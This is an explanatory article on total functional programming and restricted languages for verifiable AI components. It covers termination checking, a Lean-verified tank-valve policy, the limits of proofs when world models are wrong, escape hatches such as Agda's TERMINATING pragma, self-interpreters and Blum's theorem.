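# Total functional programming and restricted languages for building AI components that can be checked

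## What is a total language, and what is a checkable AI component?

A total functional language is a language in which every program the compiler accepts finishes and returns a result, whatever its input. A program in Python, C or Java may instead crash or run forever, and there is no general method for telling in advance which programs will. "Functional" means that programmers build everything out of mathematical functions, which map each input to an output and have no side effects. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) presented the idea as a discipline simple enough to teach to first-year students. Turner's later paper, *Total Functional Programming*, used the current name.

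Total languages are a kind of restricted language, one whose designers leave out some constructs so that a machine can answer more questions about a program. Restricted languages are attractive for AI safety because the core of a modern AI system is a neural network, a huge array of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read like a program. If some part of the system, such as its model of its surroundings or its rule for choosing actions, were instead a program in a restricted language, a machine could confirm that this part meets a stated requirement on every input before anyone switched the system on. A component is checkable when someone has written down such a requirement and a mechanical procedure can confirm that the component meets it.

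### Total and partial functions

A total function returns a result in finite time for every input of its declared type. Doubling a whole number is total. Division is partial because it has no answer when the divisor is zero, and taking the first item of a list is partial because the list may be empty.

A function can also fail by never stopping. On 31 December 2008, some of Microsoft's Zune music players froze for a day. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* traces the freeze to a loop that converts a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year. The loop runs while more than 365 days remain. Each round subtracts 365 days for an ordinary year or 366 for a leap year, but in a leap year it subtracts only if more than 366 days remain. On the last day of a leap year exactly 366 remain, so the loop keeps running without subtracting anything. A developer's blog post, Microsoft's *Hello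 w0rld*, adds that the players ran this code while starting up, so the bug disabled the whole device.

The type of that function (days in, date out) did not reveal the problem. Turner points out that in an ordinary functional language, giving an expression the type "integer" means only that the result is an integer if the computation ends successfully. Even the school algebra rule e − e = 0 fails when e never finishes computing, and ordinary proof by induction fails unless the proof treats the unending case separately. A total language does not need these exceptions.

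To make a language total, its designers must define a result for every basic operation on every input. Turner's proposal sets 0/0 to 0. In Lean, a current programming language and proof checker, 5/0 is also 0, according to *Natural Numbers* in the Lean Language Reference. For an operation that returns the first item of a list, the programmer can supply a value to return when the list is empty. These results are conventions. Totality rules out crashes and hangs, but other methods are needed to catch wrong answers. For example, a Zune that jumped to 1 January a day early would have had a total calendar function but shown the wrong date.

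Some programs, such as operating systems, should run forever. Turner accommodates them by separating data, which is finite, from codata, which may be endless, like a stream of sensor readings. A program over codata must produce each next item in finitely many steps. For finite data, the compiler's termination checker accepts a recursive definition only if it can verify that the recursion ends. Lean also lets a programmer exempt a function from this check by marking it as `partial`. *Recursive Definitions* in the Lean Language Reference explains that the function still runs, but proofs cannot use its definition.

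### From testing to proof

Testing runs a program on some of its inputs. The Zune fault appeared on one day in 1,461, so a test of 100 random dates had about a 93% chance of missing it. A proof covers every input at once, just as 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even.

What the proof establishes depends on the specification, a formal statement of what a component must or must not do. For a program that sorts names, "the output is in alphabetical order" is a bad specification because a program that discards every name and returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of software verification, suggests gaining confidence in a specification by proving that it gives the expected results on familiar cases. Its example is a program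 that decides whether a text fits a pattern, and the specification is a handful of rules for what "fits" means. One can prove from the rules that "aaab" fits "any number of a's, then a b", and that "ab" does not fit "any number of b's".

The usual tool for reasoning about anything that runs in steps is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after every step. In the Zune loop, the invariant was that the remaining days counted from 1 January of the year the loop had reached. This stayed true even while the loop was stuck, so programmers need to show that a program ends as well as that its invariant is correct.

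People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that stores definitions and proofs and checks them mechanically. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Agda. The ones that Ringer and colleagues survey produce a complete proof object, which a small part of the system, called the kernel, then checks. This is like checking a finished sudoku, which takes a minute even though solving it may have taken an hour, and doesn't require knowing how it was solved. The kernel only checks proofs, and it applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI wrote them.

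In AI, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. A world model describes how the environment changes in response to actions, such as the room warming by one degree every ten minutes while the heating is on. Showing that the room never gets colder than 15 degrees takes both, because the requirement is about the room and the policy only controls the heating. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It notes that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what effects the outputs have.

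In current AI research, the term usually means something learned from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) describes systems that predict the consequences of actions and so support planning, control and learning from imagined experience. Yu warns that accurate prediction is not enough to show safety, because errors can enter through observations, memory, or the evaluation or execution of plans.

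### A tank with a valve

All of these ideas fit into one small example. A tank holds levels 0 to 10. At each step 0, 1 or 2 units of water flow in. A valve, if open, drains 3 units during the step, though never below empty. The policy reads the level at the start of the step and opens the valve when it is 6 or more. In Lean, the world model and the policy are two short functions:

```lean
def step (level inflow : Nat) (valveOpen : Bool) : Nat :=
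  if valveOpen then level + inflow - 3 else level + inflow

def policy (level : Nat) : Bool :=
  if level ≥ 6 then true else false
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. Subtraction on it stops at zero (the Lean Language Reference gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example), which matches how a drain behaves. Neither function contains a loop, so both are total.

The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The tank runs forever, so simulation can't confirm this, but an invariant can. We use the stronger property "the level is at most 7" as the invariant and assume the tank starts empty. With 8 levels from 0 to 7 and 3 possible inflows, there are 24 cases, and the table lists the next level for each.

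| Level now | Valve | Next level, inflow 0 | Next level, inflow 1 | Next level, inflow 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | closed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | closed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | closed | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | closed | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | closed | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | open | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | open | 4 | 5 | 6 |

No entry is above 7. A tank at 7 or below therefore stays at 7 or below after one step, hence after two, hence after any number, and a level that never passes 7 never passes 10. Lean can go through the table itself:

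```lean
theorem stays_low :
    ∀ level < 8, ∀ inflow < 3,
      step level inflow (policy level) ≤ 7 := by
  decide
```

The last word calls a procedure that, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, evaluates the statement to determine whether it is true and, if it is, produces a proof. The theorem covers a single step, and the short induction just given extends it to all later steps.

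For this policy, the proof could have used the requirement "at most 10" directly instead of "at most 7", with 33 cases to check instead of 24. That doesn't work for every safe policy. If the valve opened only at levels 6 and 7 and stayed shut at 8 and above, a tank that starts empty would still be safe, because it would never reach 8. But "at most 10" would no longer be an invariant, because it allows level 9, and an inflow of 2 would then raise the level to 11. The proof would need "at most 7". In proofs of this kind, much of the thinking often goes into finding a property strong enough that every step preserves it.

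A policy that opens the valve only at level 10 really is wrong. At level 9 with an inflow of 2, the valve is shut and the tank goes to 11. Inflows of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 take the tank there from empty. A tester might well miss this, because with a steady inflow of 1 the level climbs to 10, drops to 8, and then cycles through 8, 9 and 10 forever without spilling. The proof attempt fails immediately on the case of level 9 with an inflow of 2, and the repair is to open the valve at 9.

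### A correct proof about the wrong tank

The good policy can fail despite its proof if the real pipe sometimes delivers 4 units per step. From level 5, with the valve shut, the tank rises to 9. The valve then opens, 4 units come in and 3 go out, and the level is 10. One step later it reaches 11 and the tank overflows.

The theorem is still true, and Lean's kernel made no mistake. The error is in the world model, which did not include an inflow of 4, so checking the proof again would give the same result. A better policy would not have helped either, because with 4 units coming in and at most 3 going out, the level rises at every step whatever the valve does. An inflow of 3 would have done less harm. It would have broken the bound of 7, but the level would have settled at 8 or lower, within the margin that the cautious policy leaves.

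A world model can also be wrong in less obvious ways. An engineer might reason that a tank of height 10 cannot hold 11 units and cap the result of `step` at 10. Every policy would then satisfy the specification, even one that never opens the valve, because the model could no longer represent an overflow. A proof that a policy meets the specification would be valid, but it would not show that the policy keeps the real tank from overflowing.

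Something close to the inflow of 4 destroyed a rocket. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the first Ariane 5 veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded, and that both of its inertial reference systems had failed. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure* traces the error to a routine reused from Ariane 4. A quantity related to horizontal velocity exceeded the bounds planned for the older rocket, which had a different early trajectory. Ariane's engineers were not relying on a machine-checked proof, but a proof that assumed the Ariane 4 bounds could have been valid without preventing the explosion.

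The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), presented at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He asked whether people could sleep more easily if someone proved the software of automatic launch-on-warning systems correct, and answered no. One of his cases, which Ladkin also discusses in *Limiting Program Verification*, is the American early-warning system that mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack in 1960. Any proof about that system would have relied on a description of what its radar could detect, and one that left out the moon would still have passed every formal check.

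Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, writes in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The tank theorem, for example, relates two Lean functions to a Lean inequality, not to a physical tank. Leveson adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proof addresses the smaller part of the danger, and the Zune freeze, a plain coding error of the kind that proof removes, is the less typical case. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended.

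The proof does still help to locate the cause of an overflow, because anyone who trusts the rest of the description can rule out the policy and the arithmetic and concentrate on the pipe. A flow meter with an alarm set above 2 would monitor the one assumption that failed.

A tank whose state is one number is much simpler than a robot in a street or a program that runs a company's accounts. Researchers want to handle those harder cases too, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn world models that can be formally analysed and also predict well. Whether total and restricted languages can help depends first on what programmers can no longer write once every program must finish, and whether they miss it. It also depends on whether anyone can write a useful world model, or a policy that competes with a neural network, in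 such a language, and on how much work a proof takes when checking 24 cases with `decide` is not enough.

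## How does a language guarantee that every program finishes?

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. A termination checker therefore accepts only recursion (a function calling itself) that follows a pattern it can recognise as ending. *Termination Checking in Agda-Core* (Jacques, 2026) explains that any such checker also rejects some programs that would finish.

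### How one endless definition proves 0 = 1

If a language lets a programmer define a whole number x by the equation x = x + 1, a computer that tries to work out x runs forever. In a functional language, a definition is also an equation that people can use in proofs, and subtracting x from both sides gives 0 = 1. Turner gets the same result from a function, `loop n = 1 + loop n`. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 11 gives 0 = 11, so an overflowing tank's level of 11 would equal 0 and satisfy the requirement "at most 10".

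Languages such as Haskell avoid the contradiction by adding to every type an "undefined" value, for which x − x = 0 fails. Turner objects that this extra value complicates the rest of the language. For example, the language's designer has to decide whether "false and x" returns false or hangs when x never finishes, and must make the same decision for "x and false". These two choices allow four possible versions of "and", while a total language has only one. A total language's compiler can also evaluate the parts of a program in any order, or in parallel, without changing the result.

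Proof assistants have a stronger reason to forbid endless programs, because in Lean, Agda and Rocq a proof is itself a program. A statement corresponds to a type, and a proof of the statement is a program that returns a value of that type. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof by induction is a recursive function, which proves a claim about n + 1 by calling itself for n. A false statement is a type with no values, so nobody should be able to write a program that returns one. Jacques shows in Agda what unrestricted recursion would allow:

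```agda
wrong : zero ≡ suc zero
wrong = wrong
```

The first line states that 0 equals 1 (`suc` adds one), and the second defines the proof as itself. The types match, so a type checker alone would accept this, even though the argument is circular and the program loops forever.

### Turner's rules

Turner proposed three rules to keep such programs out. One requires case analysis to be complete. A function that computes the length of a list passes if it has an equation for the empty list and another for a list with at least one item. A function that returns the first item of a list fails if it has no equation for the empty list.

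Another rule restricts recursion by letting a function call itself only on a part of its input. For example, Turner shows that the rule accepts a function that adds up the numbers in a tree by calling itself on the left and right branches, which are parts of the tree. It rejects a fast function for computing xⁿ that squares x and halves n at each step. That function does finish, but the rule treats a whole number as built up from zero by adding one, so the function may call itself on n − 1 but not on n/2. The function can be fixed by turning n into a list of its binary digits and recursing on the list. For x¹³, the digits are 1101, and four recursive calls give x · x⁴ · x⁸.

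Quicksort fails for a similar reason. It splits a list into smaller and larger items and sorts each group, but both groups are newly built lists, not parts of the original. Turner replaces it with treesort, which arranges the items in a tree and then recurses on the branches. Treesort makes exactly the same comparisons as quicksort. Turner estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the rule.

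The remaining rule concerns type definitions, and the need for it is less obvious. No type may contain a function that takes that same type as input. Turner accepts a tree whose nodes hold a function from numbers to trees, because there the tree is the function's output. This type he rejects:

```haskell
data Silly = Very (Silly -> X)

bad (Very f) = f (Very f)
```

The function `bad` never calls itself by name, so a check on recursion accepts it. But `bad (Very bad)` unpacks the inner `bad` and applies it to `Very bad`, which gives the same expression again, so the program never finishes. Hamza, Voirol and Kunčak (2019), in *System FR as Foundations for Stainless*, build the same loop in three lines of Scala, a mainstream language. Guaranteeing termination therefore requires checking types as well as recursion.

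### Inside a termination checker

Turner's recursion rule is easy to state for a function with one input. For functions that have several inputs or call one another, the compiler needs an algorithm to check that they finish. Abel (1998) described one in *foetus*. Agda's documentation cites it, and the developers of Arend, a newer proof assistant, based their checker on it.

A function can merge two sorted lists into one by comparing their first items, putting the smaller one at the front of the result, and calling itself on what remains. If either list is empty, it returns the other.

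The checker first finds the recursive calls. The merge function has two, one for each list that the smaller item may come from. For each call, the checker compares the new arguments with the function's current inputs and writes `<` if the argument is a part of the input, `=` if it is the same, and `?` if it cannot determine either. These entries form a grid called the call matrix, which compares every argument with every input. For merging, only the entries that compare each list with its own earlier value matter.

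Next the checker completes the call graph, which means that it works out the combined effect of making one call after another. A `<` combined with `<` or `=` gives `<`, two `=` give `=`, and anything combined with `?` gives `?`. This always ends, because only finitely many different grids exist. For merging, it adds one new line:

| Calls | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Take an item from the first list | < | = |
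| Take an item from the second list | = | < |
| One of each | < | < |

Finally, the checker looks for a lexical order, a ranking of the inputs that works like alphabetical order. It picks an input with no `?` and at least one `<` in its column, crosses out the lines where that input shrinks, and repeats with the remaining lines. Here it can pick the first list, which crosses out the top and bottom lines, and then the second list, which crosses out the middle one. No lines remain, so the function passes. It must finish because the second list can shrink only finitely many times before an item has to come from the first list, which can also shrink only finitely many times.

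Completing the graph matters when functions call each other. Suppose `f (n+1)` calls `g n`, and `g n` calls `f (n+1)`. The call from `f` shrinks its argument, yet the pair runs forever. Combining the two calls gives `<` followed by `?`, which is `?`, so the checker rejects both functions. In Jacques's example of a pair that passes, one function tests whether a number is even by checking whether the number before it is odd, and the other does the reverse. Both calls shrink the number, so their combination does too.

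Abel's checker also rejects a function that always finishes, one that combines two lists by taking items from each in turn. The function swaps its inputs at every call, so neither input position is seen to hold a smaller list after one call, though both do after two. Agda now uses a more permissive test, the size-change principle, which requires a shrinking input only for cycles of calls that have the same grid when repeated as when run once. A single swap is not such a cycle, but two swaps are, and the function passes because both lists shrink over two swaps. Rocq's rule, as Jacques describes it, is stricter than both tests because it requires the same input to shrink in every recursive call. Even merging fails that rule as written, because each of its calls shrinks a different list.

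### Euclid's algorithm and four ways to get it accepted

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by replacing the pair (a, b) with (b, remainder of a divided by b) until the second number is 0. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The algorithm always ends because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, but Abel's checker does not use such facts about division. It rejects even a program that divides by repeated subtraction, because it cannot verify that subtracting makes a number smaller.

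In 1995 Turner conjectured that, with practice, programmers could always recast such algorithms to fit the rule without making them slower. A three-year British project then tried to make the discipline practical. In its final report, Turner wrote that early experiments had changed the plan, because quicksort, greatest common divisor and similar functions needed rewrites that were "non-obvious and rather unnatural". This difficulty is evidence against using the rule for everyday programs, but not against total languages in general.

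The project built a more capable checker instead. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, Telford and Turner replaced the three symbols with numerical estimates of how much larger or smaller an expression can be than an input, and tracked those estimates through calls to other functions. Their method accepts Euclid's algorithm in its usual form. Because of Turing's result, it still has to reject some programs that finish, so most later languages also let programmers supply their own argument that a program finishes when the checker can't find one.

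The usual way to do that is with a decreasing measure, a whole number that gets smaller at every recursive call. In Lean:

```lean
def gcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a
  else gcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

The `termination_by` line names the measure, which is the second number. The last line proves that the measure shrinks, using a library theorem that a remainder is smaller than a positive divisor. In the run from (48, 18), the measure goes 18, 12, 6, 0. If the programmer names no measure, Lean first tries structural recursion, meaning recursion on parts of the input, on each input. If that fails, it searches for a measure.

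A measure is a special case of well-founded recursion, in which the arguments get smaller in any sense that rules out an endless descent. Ringer and colleagues use well-founded recursion for their text-pattern matcher in Rocq, with an extension that lets them write the function first and prove separately that it ends. In Hamza and colleagues' verifier for Scala, an automatic solver handles much of the proof that a function ends. For a function that merges two lists, the programmer writes that their combined length decreases, and the tool confirms it without further help. Hamza and colleagues tested the system on about 14,000 lines of code.

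This freedom can make proofs harder in Lean. As Breitner explains in *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (2025), Lean's logic has no recursive functions, so Lean translates every recursive definition into something the logic does have. When Lean translates a function by well-founded recursion, its defining equations can still be proved, but according to Lean's *Well-Founded Recursion*, the logic typically cannot unfold the function just by computing. A proof with `decide`, like the one for the tank, can then get stuck.

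Sized types include information about the size of data. The type of a filtering function, for instance, can say that it takes a list of size at most i and returns a list of size at most i. Quicksort removes one item, filters the rest and calls itself on the result, so the compiler can verify from the types that the result is smaller than the original list. *MiniAgda* (Abel, 2010) argues that this makes termination checking more robust, especially for functions that take other functions as inputs. However, Agda has barred sized types from its safe mode since version 2.6.2 because of several known soundness problems, flaws that could let someone prove a false statement.

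The crudest method is fuel. The programmer adds an input that limits the number of steps and counts it down by one at each call:

```lean
def gcdFuel : Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,        a, _ => a
  | fuel + 1, a, b =>
      if b = 0 then a else gcdFuel fuel b (a % b)
```

The recursion is now on a part of the first input, so even the simplest checker accepts it. Turner called this a "sledge-hammer approach" that works for any algorithm whose running time we can bound in advance. If the fuel runs out too early, the answer can be wrong. With 2 units of fuel, the pair (48, 18) gives 12, which does not divide 18. A starting supply equal to the second number is always enough here, because that number drops by at least one per step, but someone has to prove it. Alternatively, the function can return an explicit "out of fuel" result, which its caller must handle. McBride's *Turing-Completeness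 Totally Free* generalises the idea by having the program only describe its recursive calls, so that whoever runs it can decide how to execute them.

### Control loops that never stop

A server or a tank controller is supposed to run forever, so no decreasing measure can prove that it finishes. Turner solves this by treating an operating system as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses. Streams are codata, so the compiler has to check productivity, which means that each next item arrives in finitely many steps.

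A compiler can guarantee this most simply by requiring every recursive call to come directly after an item that the program has already produced. Turner's stream of ones, `ones = 1 <> ones`, passes because it produces a 1 before it refers to itself. The arguments of the recursive call are unrestricted and may even grow. A function that tries to add up an endless stream fails because it would have to reach the end before returning anything.

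The tank's controller takes three lines of Agda, where `hd` is the next item of a stream and `tl` is everything after it:

```agda
control : Stream Nat → Stream Bool
hd (control levels) = policy (hd levels)
tl (control levels) = control (tl levels)
```

The program's input is the stream of level readings. The next valve command is the policy's decision on the next reading, and all later commands come from the same program run on the later readings. According to Agda's *Coinduction* page, Agda allows definitions of this form when the programmer turns on the `--guardedness` option.

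Suppose an engineer wants the controller to send a command only when the valve has to move. If no water flows into the tank, the valve stays shut and the program reads levels forever without sending a command. The compiler rejects this version because the search for the next command may never end. Sending a command at every step, including "no change", solves the problem.

As with ordinary recursion, the simple rule rejects some good programs. The definition `evens = 2 : map (+2) evens` produces 2, then adds 2 to each item of the stream to get 4, 6 and so on. It never gets stuck, but the simple rule rejects it because the self-reference is inside another function, `map`. The checker from Turner's project accepts it. Abel notes in *Coinduction in Agda via Copatterns and Sized Types* (2016) that a decreasing measure does not help in such cases, because nothing in the input has to shrink. Sized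 types can help. Hamza and colleagues give a stream a type which guarantees that its first n items are produced in finite time, and prove this for every n by recursion on n. This recursion is not part of the running program.

A program that is guaranteed to finish may still take far too many steps to be practical. Abel's checker accepts the Ackermann function, a standard example of very fast growth. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and since the program builds its result by adding one at a time, no computer will ever finish the calculation. A controller that ran this calculation would formally count as productive but be useless in practice. Turner's project report acknowledges that many uses also need a guarantee of feasible time and memory, and points to languages that accept only programs whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input.

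### Defaults and escape hatches

Six widely used languages differ in how much they insist on, and all of them let a programmer opt out.

| Language | What it requires by default | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | Recursion that passes the size-change test | `TERMINATING` or `NON_TERMINATING` |
| Rocq | One input that shrinks structurally in every call | `Unset Guard Checking` |
| Lean | Structural recursion or a decreasing measure | `partial` or `unsafe` |
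| Idris 2 | Complete case analysis, but not termination | Marking a function `partial`; `assert_total` overrides the check on a function marked `total` |
| F* | A decreasing measure | The `Dv` label in a function's type |
| Dafny | A decreasing measure | `decreases *` on a procedure or loop |

Unlike the other languages, Idris checks termination only when the programmer asks, either for a single function or for a whole file. F* and Dafny use an automatic solver to prove that a measure decreases, which saves work when the solver succeeds. Jhala and Vazou, in *Refinement Types* (2020), prefer to restrict the questions such a solver has to answer, because its rules of thumb can be brittle and a programmer may struggle to find out why a check failed.

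Some ways of opting out of the termination check are riskier than others. Agda's *Termination Checking* page explains that `TERMINATING` switches the check off and makes Agda treat the function as if it had passed. With that label, `wrong = wrong` would count as a proof that 0 equals 1, so safe mode forbids the label. `NON_TERMINATING` is less risky because Agda never runs the function while checking proofs. Rocq's switch carries the same risk as `TERMINATING`, but the command `Print Assumptions` shows whether a theorem relies on it.

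Lean's `partial` is designed so that it cannot be used to prove a false theorem. Lean hides a partial function's definition from proofs and requires evidence that the function's return type has at least one value. The type "1 = 0" has no values, so Lean rejects a looping `partial` proof of it. `unsafe` removes this requirement, but Lean does not let theorems refer to unsafe functions. If the main loop of a Lean controller is marked with either keyword, the compiler has not checked that the next command will ever arrive.

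## What can no longer be written when every program must finish?

The clearest loss is the language's own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language, runs it on a given input and returns the result. Programmers have written Python interpreters in Python, but Turner, quoted in Verkleij's *A study in meta*, concluded that no total language can be used to write its own interpreter.

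### A number that would equal itself plus one

A computer stores each program's text as a distinct long number, called the program's code. Let `eval(n, x)` be the result of running program n on the whole number x, or 0 if n is not the code of an accepted program. In a total language every accepted program finishes, so `eval` is defined for every n and x. A Python programmer could implement it by running the language's checker on the text, then running the program if the checker accepts it.

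Suppose the total language could express `eval` too. It could then also express this function:

```text
d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1
```

Like every program in the language, `d` has a code, say k. By the definition of `d`, d(k) = eval(k, k) + 1. But eval(k, k) is the result of running program k, which is `d`, on the input k, so eval(k, k) = d(k). Therefore d(k) = d(k) + 1. No whole number satisfies this equation, so the language cannot express `eval`.

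Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Suppose the first three programs return 0, add 3 and square their input.

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: return 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 1: add 3 | 3 | **4** | 5 |
| 2: square | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| `d` | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The function `d` adds one to each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every program n on input n and cannot appear in the list.

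In Python the same definition causes no contradiction, because d(k) never returns a value. To compute d(k), the computer runs `d` on k, which requires computing d(k) again, and so on forever.

A better termination checker would not remove the limit. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) notes that the argument applies to any collection of total functions that can express something like "+ 1". Adding `eval` as a built-in operation doesn't help either, because the enlarged language has new programs and still can't express its own evaluator.

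A total language can still be used for many tasks that take programs as input, as long as those programs do not have to be run. A compiler only translates, and translation ends even if the translated program would loop forever. CompCert, which Ringer and colleagues describe as a realistic optimising compiler for C, is written in Coq.

### The self-interpreter of 2016

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) therefore surprised specialists by presenting a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a small total language whose programs can take types as inputs and compute new types from them. The result is consistent with the diagonal argument because this interpreter does a different job from the one the argument rules out and receives its programs in a different form.

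Érdi (2015), in slides on *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, uses an example to explain what an interpreter does. In a language with numbers, addition and text, the expressions 3 + 5, "3 + 5", 8 and "8" are all different. One kind of interpreter turns the text "3 + 5" back into the program 3 + 5, which the computer can then run as usual. Another kind, a reducer, turns the text "3 + 5" into the text "8". Brown and Palsberg's interpreter is the first kind.

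It also receives programs with their types attached. The representation of a program that returns a number has a different type from that of a program that returns a function. The function `d` uses one value both as a program and as that program's input. In F-omega the types of the two uses need not match, so the type checker can reject the expression that would produce the contradiction.

The simplest version of their interpreter represents a program by inserting an unknown function m into it. For example, `double 4` becomes "for any m, `(m double) 4`". This can't run until someone supplies m, so it counts as data. To run the program, the interpreter supplies the function that returns its input unchanged, which turns the expression back into `double 4`. The paper's main construction also allows other operations on a represented program, such as measuring its size.

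Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter can be met in practically any total language that has numbers and pairs. One can represent a program as a pair of its code and its already computed value, and have the interpreter return the value. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition. He said that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter had good structural properties that his own lacked, and asked readers for a definition that would capture them.

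Bauer also proved a limit on self-interpreters, which Verkleij sets out in a more general form. If the representations of all programs have the same type, such as numbers or text, then a typed language of this family in which every program finishes cannot have a self-interpreter, even one that only recovers the program. The proof uses such an interpreter to build, for any function, an input that the function leaves unchanged, which is impossible for a function such as "add one".

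In practice, an interpreter receives text, checks it for type errors, and returns either a result or an error message. Ding and Zhang then applied the limit to F-omega, proving that the language cannot contain both such an interpreter and an operation that joins the text of a function to the text of its input. Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, built an interpreter that computes results, but for a language with recursive types, which allow the kind of loop that Turner's rule on types excludes. The older limit still applies to software that receives programs as text.

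### How far total languages reach

Logicians can describe exactly what some total languages can express. Kurt Gödel's System T has whole numbers, functions and one form of recursion, from n to n − 1. *A Programming Problem* (Harper, 2008) states that System T can express exactly those functions on numbers that first-order arithmetic can prove total. First-order arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, with induction. One can extract a System T program from a proof that a function always returns a result, and conversely, first-order arithmetic can prove that each System T program finishes.

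System F, in which functions can also take types as inputs, corresponds in the same way to second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers. System F can express the evaluator for System T. Harper challenged his colleagues to write it, warning that it seemed hard because the program must implicitly contain a proof that covers every termination argument available in first-order arithmetic. System F cannot express its own evaluator. Lean and Rocq can express more functions than System F, but they cannot express their own evaluators either.

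Ordinary software runs well within these limits. Suppose an algorithm takes at most B(n) steps on an input of size n, and System T can compute B. A System T program can then compute B(n) and use it as fuel to simulate the algorithm for up to that many steps. An EPFL entry on total programming gives the example of quicksort, whose recursion never goes deeper than the length of the list, so the length is enough fuel. An algorithm cannot be written in System T only if no function that System T can compute bounds its running time, and those functions include 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and others that grow much faster.

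The logician Reuben Goodstein described a process that does run that long. It starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The process always reaches 0. It takes five steps from 3, but from 4 the number of steps has about 121 million digits. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that first-order arithmetic is too weak to prove that the process always ends, so no program in System T can count the steps for every starting number. A short Python program can in principle, but it would take far too long to finish for 4.

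### Blum's theorem on the length of programs

Even if a total language can express a function, the program may have to be much longer than in an ordinary language. *On the Size of Machines* (Blum, 1967) proves that, for any total language for functions on whole numbers and any computable rate of growth, the total language can express some function whose shortest program there is longer by at least that much. The difference can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, where n is the length of the function's shortest program in the ordinary language. Robert Harper's blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) brought this theorem back to programmers' attention.

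A version of the proof reuses the diagonal argument. Suppose an evaluator for the total language takes 10,000 characters of Python. A few more lines can list every program in the total language of up to 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ characters. Let g(i) be the result of running the i-th program on the list on the input i, plus 1, and let g(i) be 0 once the list runs out. The whole Python program for g takes far less than 20,000 characters. No program on the list computes g, because the i-th program gives a different answer for i. The total language can still express g as a finite table of answers, with 0 for every other input. But any program for g in that language, including the table, must have more than 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

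Harper explains the difference by where the argument for termination goes. A program in a language such as System T must contain that argument in its own code, while programmers in an ordinary language give it separately from the code or not at all.

The g of this proof has no practical use, and Harper concedes that one can always argue that the bad cases will never come up. He responds with a practical example, the greatest common divisor. In System T a recursive call can only go from n to n − 1, so a program that computes the divisor needs a timer that counts down by ones, which makes the code longer and slower. This complaint is fair for System T but much less so for newer total languages. In Lean, Euclid's algorithm keeps its usual form and needs two extra lines to show that it ends. Harper also points to NuPRL, an older proof assistant that keeps the termination proof separate from the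 code so that it doesn't slow the program. Blum's theorem still applies to the program and its proof taken together.

Harper's other example is harder to answer. It is a loop that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture states that every starting number reaches 1, and it had been open for decades when he wrote. Python runs the loop without a proof that it always ends. A total language rejects the loop in this form until someone supplies that proof, and the accepted program must include it, so a long proof makes the program long.

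### Finishing is not the same as finishing in time

The Ackermann function shows how suddenly a total program can become too slow to run. In Lean:

```lean
def ack : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     n     => n + 1
  | m + 1, 0     => ack m 1
  | m + 1, n + 1 => ack m (ack (m + 1) n)
```

It always ends, by the same kind of ranking as merging two lists. But the second input can jump to an enormous value whenever the first one drops, and the cost jumps with it:

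| m | `ack m 1` | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 13 | 106 |
| 4 | 65,533 | 2,862,984,010 |
| 5 | 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 …, with 65,536 twos, minus 3 | more than the value itself |

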